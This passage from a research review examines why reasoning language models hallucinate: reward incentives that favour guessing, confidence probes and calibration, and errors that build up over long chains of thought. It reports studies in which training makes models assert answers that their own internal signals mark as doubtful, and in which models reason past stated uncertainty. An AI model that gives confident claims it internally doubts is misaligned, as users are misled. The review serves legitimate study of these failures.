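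If lost facts were the main cause of a rise in hallucination, accuracy would fall sharply. The invented model in the bookkeeping example guesses on 90% of the questions it can't answer. For it to give 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions, about 22 more questions would have to become unanswerable, and its right answers would fall by about 19. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fits this pattern. The four models that Yao and colleagues tested with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't, because their accuracy rose.

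The binary-reward experiments by Wei and colleagues don't fit the knowledge-gap explanation either. Right and wrong answers both increased, which is possible only if the model abstained less. Knowledge gaps determine how many questions a model can answer only by guessing, but except in a few damaged models, they can hardly explain why a reasoning version guesses wrong more often than the model it came from. Comparisons between product generations, such as o1 and o3, are less clear because the models may also differ in pretraining.

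### What search changes

Search tools can fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Guo and Li point out that a model with access to outside documents doesn't have to store every fact in its own memory, and a search can also find facts that were never in the training text. If search reduced the invented model's unanswerable questions from 60 to 10, its wrong answers would fall from about 51 to about 13, even if its guessing rate stayed the same. Reducing that rate from 90% to 20% without search would have about the same effect.

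Some gaps remain because nobody has published every birthday and some questions have no answer. Documents can also mislead a model or leave out the fact it needs. The Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained with a binary reward still gave many wrong answers when it had web pages to consult. Other errors don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although every letter was in the question.

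Search also helps only if the model uses it. None of the three chatbots that invented a meaning for PGGB searched the web, either because they had no access or because they didn't choose to. A model that decides when to search has to detect that its answer is unreliable, which it must also do to abstain.

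## Can a reasoning model tell what it does not know?

The grading-incentive account assumes that a model has some signal that an answer is unreliable, but that training has taught it to answer anyway. Without that signal, a penalty for wrong answers could only teach the model to abstain at random or on everything. The small chat models that Wei and colleagues trained with a ternary reward did better, giving up far more wrong answers than right ones. It is less clear how good the signal is in reasoning models, and whether it survives their training.

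### Three ways to measure the signal

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the percentage is generated text, so training can shape it. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that small chat models reported confidence at the top of the scale on roughly 90% or more of questions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how committed a model is to its answer. It is a better predictor of whether the model will later keep the answer than of whether the answer is right.

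Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the model gives its most common answer. A model with no information about a birthday tends to give a different date each time. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, though, and the method misses any error that the model repeats.

Researchers with access to the model's internals can also train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to predict whether its answer is right. They record the activations at a fixed point, such as just before the answer, label each recording by whether the answer was right, train the probe on these recordings, and test it on new questions. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the answer is right, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can alter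 the activations, which is called steering, and check whether the model's behavior changes.

### Ranking answers and getting the level right

A confidence signal can rank answers well and still be far too high, so researchers report two measures. AUROC, which measures ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps.

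Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 60% confidence for every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B gives 99% for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, although its average confidence is about 97% and only 60% of its answers are right.

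*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small model on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The paper points out that a model can get a calibration error near zero by always stating its average success rate, which doesn't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Before any further training, the tested model ranked its attempts fairly well by confidence. It succeeded on 56% of the quarter of tasks it was most confident about, compared with 20% overall.

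The grading-incentive account depends more on whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones than on whether its confidence is calibrated. A reward for abstaining could teach model B to answer only when its confidence is above 97%, which would remove every error. The same reward could not help model A choose which questions to decline unless training also gave it a better signal of which answers are likely to be wrong.

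The invented model from the bookkeeping example shows how much the ranking matters. It can't answer 60 of 100 questions but guesses on most of them, so it gets about 43 of the 100 right and 51 wrong. Suppose it learns to decline 80% of those 60 questions by abstaining whenever its confidence is below some cutoff. The table shows how many of the questions it can answer it would also decline at different AUROCs. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. The table assumes that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups.

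| AUROC | Answerable questions also declined | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 of 40 | 39 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 7 of 40 | 33 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 15 of 40 | 25 | 12 |
| 0.65 | 25 of 40 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 32 of 40 | 9 | 11 |

Wrong answers fall by about the same amount in every row, but with a poor signal the model also loses most of its right answers.

### What the signal looked like before reasoning models

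In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model usually gave a probability near 50%, whatever the answer. With examples, its probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

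"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes training the largest model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. For each trivia question, the model gave 30 sampled answers, and the target was the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the predictor's AUROC was 0.86. It reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on grade-school word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. This suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to trivia.

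Anthropic's models looked badly calibrated after further training on human preferences, but a single adjustment that made all their probabilities less extreme largely fixed this on three tests. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that such an adjustment couldn't fix.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues later looked for the source of the signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler components. Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories.

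These components affect whether the model abstains. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" component in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Doing so could also make it decline a question about a famous player. When they removed the component from the model's weights, the model abstained much less. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

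Ferrando and colleagues found these components with an autoencoder trained on the base model, so pretraining had already produced the signal. Fine-tuning probably connected it to a reply like "I don't know". This fits the grading-incentive account, which needs a signal that post-training can either use or ignore. But the connection was incomplete, because the chat model leaned towards "yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name. They also found a component that predicted a small Gemma chat model's errors on questions it had chosen to answer, with an AUROC of 0.73.

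### A hallucination from a false sense of familiarity

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model. A circuit (a group of connected components) is active by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions a name familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, components for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. These components stay inactive for an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" components, Claude answered that Batkin plays chess.

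The same thing can happen without intervention. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the "known entity" component may still become active and switch off the default circuit. The model then produces a plausible false answer. This error does not require a reward for guessing, because it comes from treating familiarity with a name as knowledge about the person.

A defender of the grading-incentive account could reply that training determines how much familiarity switches off the default circuit, and that heavier penalties for wrong answers would raise that threshold. A higher threshold would prevent some errors, but the model would also decline some questions about familiar people that it can answer. A better signal would have to reflect familiarity with the particular fact instead of the name. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the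 model's computation, even on short prompts.

### Confidence in reasoning models

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with a probe in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered every question ten times, with 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks. The probe used the activations between the end of the chain of thought and the answer, and the researchers trained it only on TriviaQA. The results below are for Qwen3-14B.

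| Benchmark | Right answers | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.66 | 0.08 |

The model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by more on harder benchmarks, while the probe's estimates stayed close to the actual share of right answers. Stated confidence was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than at estimating how often the model was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 on EntityQuestions and 0.71 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.91 and 0.83 for the probe. The model was therefore closer to model B than to model A, which suggests that a reward could teach it a useful cutoff.

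The signal was weakest on SimpleQA, where Ministral's AUROC was 0.53 for stated confidence and 0.63 for the probe. Abstaining mattered most there, because the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly.

The probe was also poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Its AUROC was only about 0.65 on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. That is enough to decide when to abstain, but not to pick the right answer from several attempts.

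These results show that reasoning models can be badly overconfident, but not whether reasoning causes the overconfidence. Xi and colleagues cite two 2025 studies (Yoon et al.; Tao et al.) as evidence that reasoning reduces overconfidence somewhat. The review *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites other studies in which confidence stayed high on wrong answers and could rise as the chain of thought grew longer.

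Yao and colleagues measured confidence as the agreement among ten answers to the same TriviaQA question. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in a model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 in a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, and from 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, which they say was trained to imitate a stronger model. The Qwen3-14B result makes it harder to blame binary rewards for the overconfidence that Xi and colleagues found in that model, because it could have come from imitation.

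*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested this more directly by training Qwen3-8B using GRPO with a correctness reward. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Its confidence also became nearly uniform, with the variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Reasoning could improve a model's confidence estimates while the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason makes them worse. Switching reasoning on in a finished model tests the effect of the chain of thought, which can expose problems with an answer. To test the effect of the reward, studies compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. That reward favors whichever answer is most often right and gives no credit for expressing doubt.

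### Lost or only disconnected?

Changing the reward after training may not bring abstention back if binary reward has destroyed the model's internal signal of what it does not know. If binary reward has only disconnected that signal from the decision to answer, retraining can still use it. Researchers can test which has happened by fitting a probe before training and applying it unchanged afterwards.

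Bottman and Oblomkov did this with a 3-billion-parameter model that had to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. They rewarded the model for claiming that it follows, even without a valid proof. In ten training runs, the model ended up making this claim nearly every time, including when it was false. The probe still mostly ranked true cases above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. But training had raised the scores of the false cases, so with its original cutoff the probe classified 55–98% of them as true.

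This is clear evidence that a model can keep a signal that its answers no longer reflect. However, the model could work out the truth from the prompt, whereas on a factual question it has to assess its own memory. The reward was also given for one particular unproved claim, whereas an ordinary binary reward is given only for correct answers.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, saved at intervals during reinforcement learning with ordinary correctness rewards. They planted mistakes in the model's solutions to grade-school math problems. Probes for one kind of mistake had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.84 in all 13 versions, with no clear trend, and results for two other kinds were similarly flat. The same method could distinguish early versions from late ones at the final answer, with an AUROC of 0.93, but did little better than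 chance at the reasoning steps. Training seems to have changed how the model produces its answer more than how it represents mistakes.

The model was small, though, and its accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so longer training might do more damage. The earliest version had also already had 200 training steps, so any change during those steps would be missed.

A probe could stop working after training because the model still has the same information but represents it differently. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trained separate probes before and after GRPO to distinguish reasoning from factual recall. Both worked, but the pattern of activations they relied on had changed in places.

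The main evidence that the signal disappears comes from Yao and colleagues, whose table of probe results appears to contain a copying error. Bottman and Oblomkov cite contrary evidence from 2026 work by Shi and others on supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning made models worse at expressing "I don't know", but probes could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, including probes fitted before the fine-tuning.

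A model can also learn to express the signal in its stated confidence. Xi and colleagues took chains of thought from Qwen3-14B, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. On benchmarks outside the training data, the fine-tuned model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the original reasoning model. Because they started from the base model, this doesn't show that the reasoning model could be recalibrated as easily.

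On balance, the evidence favors disconnection over loss. But it is weakest for the case that matters most for hallucination, in which a model trained with binary rewards must judge its own recall of facts. Only one of these before-and-after tests, by Yao and colleagues, covers that case, and its probe results need checking.

### Is the question a category error?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that there is any such signal to disconnect. They call the grading-incentive account a category error because it attributes knowledge and uncertainty to a system that can have neither. Their argument runs as follows:

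1. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, learns which words tend to occur together. It does not represent the things those words refer to.
2. A low probability therefore indicates that the training text contained few similar passages. It does not indicate that the model lacks a fact.
3. The model must always produce a continuation, so where the training text is sparse, it fills the gap with something plausible.
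4. It can learn to write "I don't know", but only as a phrase that suits certain contexts. Rewarding the phrase can't teach the model when it is ignorant, because ignorance "has no internal correlate".

Researchers who tested a program they call a Licensing Oracle conclude that only an external check can prevent hallucination. The program compared the model's claims with a structured database and blocked any it couldn't validate. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, it let no false answers through.

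That result shows that checking claims against a reliable database works, but it is little evidence about what happens inside a transformer. The same program would also stop false claims written by a person, and that would not show that people have no sense of what they know.

The third step is true but does not rule out abstention, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn the phrase, so the dispute is over whether anything inside the model can trigger it at the right times. Ferrando and colleagues found components that were active on names the model had no correct facts about, and changing these components changed whether the model abstained. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) probed activations recorded before the model had written anything and detected unanswerable math problems with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.95 on two datasets.

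Models can also learn to abstain selectively, as the ternary-reward models of Wei and colleagues did. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was wrong with them. The model did this about as well as much larger models without this training, or better.

The grading-incentive account doesn't depend on whether such a signal is real knowledge of one's own ignorance or only reflects the density of text patterns. Rewards can train a model to abstain if some internal quantity is usually lower when the answer is wrong.

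The objection has a fair point about what the signal measures. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their predictor might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it. They found that models were only somewhat better at predicting their own success than another model's. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports that probes moved between three models kept 89–96% of their above-chance AUROC. The models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, so much of what the probes detected was probably general difficulty.

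A question's general difficulty is a useful guide to whether a model will answer it correctly, because models get most obscure questions wrong. But it is misleading when a model happens to have learned an obscure fact or is wrong about a famous subject, as when Claude makes mistakes about people whose names it recognizes.

### When the model is confident and wrong

A model with perfectly calibrated confidence and ideal incentives would still make some confident errors. If it answers 100 questions with 90% confidence, it should get about ten wrong, yet answering all of them would be the correct choice under an open rubric with a 75% threshold. A threshold above 90% would prevent those errors, but it would also remove about 90 correct answers.

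Real models make more such errors because they are overconfident when they state high probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about future events and then states a probability. Its probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50%, but when it stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time, and when it stated 93%, only 70%. A probe of the model's internal signal cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044, so better use of that signal would correct part of the overconfidence.

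Errors are hardest to catch when the model's internal signal is also wrong. On PopQA questions, the probes in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* flagged confident errors 21–32 percentage points less often than errors made with uncertainty. A model may make a confident error because it learned a falsehood that its training text repeats, mistook a familiar name for a known fact, or stored a false claim in a way it can't distinguish from a true one, as Guo and Li's theory of limited memory predicts. Asking the question again doesn't help if the model repeats the same answer.

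A different reward can't teach a model to abstain on errors that look the same internally as right answers without making it abstain on those right answers too. A search tool that the model uses only when in doubt won't catch these errors either. An external check like the one Ackermann and Emanuilov propose runs on every answer, however confident the model is, so it could catch them if its database contains the relevant facts.

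## Do errors build up over long chains of reasoning?

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and one mistake along the way can also make them confidently wrong, even when they know every fact they need. In the bookkeeping formula, such mistakes raise the slip rate, the share of answerable questions that the model gets wrong.

### The simplest model and its limits

Suppose a chain has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and a single wrong step makes the result wrong. The whole chain is then right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step chain is right only about 37% of the time.

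Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, on a slide where he called language models of this kind doomed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, instead calculate how long a chain can be for a given success rate. If each step has accuracy *p*, the longest chain with success rate *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the chain about ten times as long.

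The error model overestimates how often chains end up wrong if the language model can notice and repair its errors. The table keeps the 1% chance of an error at each step but adds a chance of recovering at each step after an error.

| Chance of repair at each step | Chains on track after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 10% | 91% |

The model is too optimistic if accuracy falls as the text grows longer, or if one error makes others more likely. The second effect can't change the share of chains with no errors, because it starts only after an error has occurred. But it makes recovery harder and adds more false statements to long answers.

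### Snowballing

The best-known evidence that errors build up is older than reasoning models. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

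In such separate sessions, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false supporting claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Missing knowledge can't explain the claims they recognized as false. The models seem to have made those claims because they fitted the answer they had already given.

These questions were unusually hard for the models. GPT-4 got only 17% right, far below the 50% expected from coin flips. It could score that low because every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would fail nearly every time. When prompted to think step by step, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims.

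By default, reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so they don't commit to an answer early, but they can still build on a false step. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples that contain a wrong solution, followed by an acknowledgment of the mistake and a correction.

Errors still build up when newer models write long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, used a language model with web search to check the claims in such answers from Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to lack support if the claim before it also lacked support, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 in one with 8 billion.

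The 8-billion-parameter model did better than the smallest one on these figures, although the paper's title suggests that larger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these figures by the ratios shows that after an unsupported claim, the chance fell from about 80% to about 50%. The ratio rose because the chance fell more after a supported claim.

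Unsupported claims may also cluster because part of a topic is obscure, without one causing the next. To address this, Chakrabarti compared a model's word probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two diverged too far, the intervention steered the first model away from words on which they disagreed unusually strongly. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. The procedure held the average disagreement constant, but the stronger model helped to choose the words, so its knowledge may also have influenced the answers.

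The later errors were also harder to detect. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated samples, was about 30% lower for an unsupported claim that directly followed another one than for the first in a run. So a model that abstains when its samples differ in meaning would be more likely to catch the original error than the errors that follow from it. However, Chakrabarti studied only finished answers, not chains of thought.

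### Planting errors and measuring what follows

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether errors cause more errors. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This task needs no outside knowledge or planning. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. That implies an average accuracy below about 95.5% per step, so accuracy must have fallen after the first step.

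The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Updates at turn 100 were less accurate when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still reduced their accuracy.

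Planted errors had no such effect on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing a pattern. Another possible reason is that the set-up removes old chains of thought from the conversation, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting older turns also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Telling models to recheck earlier totals was less reliable, because they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

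The experiment doesn't show that reasoning models recover from every kind of error. The planted mistakes were in answers from earlier turns, not in the chain of thought the model was writing. A model could ignore a wrong total from ten turns ago and still rely on a false step from the previous paragraph of its current reasoning.

In another test, the models received all the words at once. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than about six numbers without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100. The table shows the longest list that each of four reasoning models from 2025 could add with at least 80% success. The last column applies the *p*ⁿ model to those lengths, which assumes that the models never correct an error.

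| Model | Steps | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

On mechanical work, then, a long chain of thought prevents far more errors than it introduces. Agents, which carry out tasks over many actions, work in less orderly conditions. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like this happened in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These estimates rest on judgments about written notes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake simply because it can't do the task.

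A model can also fail a long task by losing track of its place. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a paper from October 2026, studied a counter that the model writes down and reads back at every step. Adding blocks of text to the context harmed the counter far more than it harmed the processing of individual items. The paper also cites work by Laban and others in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

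### When checking makes an answer worse

An error inside a chain of thought is harder to study, because researchers have to decide which step went wrong. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning steps of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their reasoning score measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes across its later layers. They treat a large change as a sign of deep reasoning and a small one as a sign of shallow pattern-matching. To check the score, they added irrelevant remarks to math problems, and the steps where these remarks misled the model had lower scores.

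In chains that contained hallucinations, the score fluctuated more during the early steps. Later steps also attended more to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. Sun and colleagues describe this as backtracking to flawed steps, but their measure selects those steps by score and doesn't check whether they were wrong.

They also looked at sudden, extreme jumps in the score. The step before a jump was often correct, and the high-scoring step introduced an error. They call this spurious verification, in which the model reconsiders a correct step and replaces it with a false one. They blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. However, the model they tested learned to reason by imitating R1, and the evidence is correlational, so it can't show that the reward was responsible.

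Reflection can also leave a false premise in place. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, Kang and others found that reflection mostly confirms a model's first answer. If that answer rests on a mistake, the extra text may make it look better supported without testing it. The survey also describes models that received a correct answer, discarded it and went on reasoning. It cites *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) on a related failure, overconfidence about knowledge a model hasn't properly absorbed.

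### Two hundred errors classified by hand

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) is a rare attempt to attribute a reasoning model's errors to particular causes. Li and Ng first compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA and HalluQA (a Chinese test) measure how often a model's answers are truthful, and HaluEval measures how often it picks the correct one of two answers. The table gives these percentages for three pairs of models, with the ordinary model first.

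| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

Li and Ng conclude that reasoning training greatly increases hallucination, but o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The lowest scores are also suspicious. Random guessing would get 50% on HaluEval, so a score of 11.6% suggests many replies failed for some other reason, such as not answering in the required form.

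They then took 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and read R1's replies. They sorted the errors into four groups:

- Most came from a false step in the reasoning, which led to a wrong answer.
- The next most common problem was a mismatch, in which the reasoning was correct but the final answer was not.
- In cases of overthinking, the chain contained what the model needed for the right answer, but it continued and ended up with a wrong one.
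- The rest included incomplete replies and answers that didn't match the reference.

This ranking supports the idea that many of R1's additional errors arise in its chain of thought, but it doesn't show how many of them involve build-up. A false step may come from a slip, a fact the model never learned, or a guess it made while reasoning, and all three would fall into the largest group. Mismatch and overthinking look more like failures of reasoning, because the model could have reached the right answer.

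The sample includes only questions that R1 got wrong and V3 got right, which further limits the result. R1 got 48.2% of the HaluEval questions wrong and V3 got 29.4% wrong, so such questions could make up between 39% and 100% of R1's errors, depending on how much the two models' errors overlap. The sample also leaves out questions that V3 got wrong and R1 got right, so it can't show the net effect of reasoning. Some of the disagreements will be due to chance, since R1 would be wrong and V3 right a quarter of the time if both guessed at random between two answers. And because HaluEval offers no option to abstain, the classification can't show whether R1 had become less willing to abstain.

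### Rewarding true steps

Li and Ng attribute the increase in hallucination to the binary reward, but mainly for reasons other than how it scores abstention. They argue that rare rewards make training unstable, that the model must keep its output varied to find correct answers, and that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change.

The last point is sound, and matches what happens in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. The other two are weaker. Their formula for the variance of an update contains *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, so the variance shrinks towards zero as correct answers become rare. It is large only relative to the square of the average update. That ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 when *p* is 1%. The point about varied output conflicts with several studies in the survey by Hu and colleagues, which found that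 reinforcement learning makes output less varied.

Their remedy also rewards the reasoning steps. A separate program compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. The sentence earns +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The method adds the average of these scores to the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. A correct reply with two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted would earn 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The method also reverses the training signal for false sentences in a successful reply, to discourage them, and for true sentences in a failed reply, to encourage them.

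Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 2,000 multi-step factual questions and about 8,000 math problems scored only by their answers. Accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48% to 83%, and truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38% to 58%. Some of that improvement would come from any further training, but the method also beat ordinary GRPO with the same data on both HaluEval and a math test.

A reward can therefore reduce false statements without giving any credit for "I don't know". This suggests that rewards may contribute to hallucination by leaving false steps unpunished when only the final answer is scored, as well as by encouraging guesses. However, the method needs reliable source passages during training, so it is harder to apply where nobody has written down the relevant facts.

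### More time to think

If errors built up steadily, giving a model more time to think should make it less accurate. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy typically rises with the length of the chain and then falls. Wrong answers also tend to come with longer chains than right ones, perhaps partly because harder questions take longer. Researchers control for difficulty by varying the thinking time on the same questions.

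*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested the effect of more thinking on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions. More thinking consistently improved accuracy only in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it increased hallucinations in both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

Gemini gave more right answers and more wrong answers after long chains of reasoning, so it must have answered some questions that it would have declined after a short chain. A simple build-up of errors can't explain this, because it wouldn't have improved accuracy. GPT-5-mini probably changed in a similar way, since it normally abstains on most SimpleQA questions and so could start answering many of them.

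More thinking can replace an abstention with a guess. Experiments by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues showed that it can also recover a fact or introduce a false claim. Measuring accuracy alone can't separate these effects.

### Drifting into error or reasoning past doubt

Two long chains of reasoning can end in the same wrong answer for different reasons. In one, the model was heading toward the right answer until it made a mistake. In the other, it never knew the answer, was unsure from the start, and kept reasoning until a guess seemed good enough.

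One way to distinguish them is to stop the chain at several points and ask the model either to answer or to abstain. If it drifted into error, it should tend to answer correctly at the early stops and wrongly at the later ones. If it started out uncertain but reasoned its way to an answer anyway, it should abstain early and answer wrongly later. If it gives the same wrong answer from the start, the reasoning caused neither problem. Stopping a model early may itself change its behavior, so the results would not be conclusive.

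Researchers can also ask the model about a suspicious step in a new session, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the model rejects the claim there, it had the knowledge but didn't use it. Reading the chain alone is less reliable because, according to Hu and colleagues, a chain of thought often leaves out considerations that influenced the answer.

Binary reward may train models to reason past their doubts. Suppose a model expresses doubt in all 16 of its training replies to a question, and one happens to end in a correct guess. GRPO strongly reinforces that reply's whole chain, including the sentence in which the model sets its doubt aside, and slightly discourages the other 15, including any that end in "I don't know". Over many questions, this would reinforce whatever reasoning leads from doubt to an answer.

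No experiment has yet isolated this process, but the behavior it predicts occurs. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning chains that expressed uncertainty but ended in a definite answer. Hu and colleagues describe models that identify a question's missing premise early on, then speculate at length about what the user meant. Counting all such errors as failures of long reasoning would therefore understate the possible effect of grading.

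### Which tasks are most exposed

Errors have little chance to build up when a question asks for a single fact, because the model only has to recall one item. Most wrong answers come from questions it can't answer. On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini gave many more wrong answers than GPT-5-mini mostly because it attempted more questions, not because its chains of reasoning were faulty.

Errors can build up more in tasks with many dependent steps. The invented model from the bookkeeping example gets 2 of its 40 answerable questions wrong. If each of those 40 questions instead took 20 steps, with 99% accuracy per step and no correction of mistakes, the model would get about 7 wrong. With 100 steps, it would get about 25 wrong, which is about half the 49 wrong answers it gives by guessing on the other 60 questions. In a coding task where the model has all the files it needs, faulty steps could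 easily be the main source of error.

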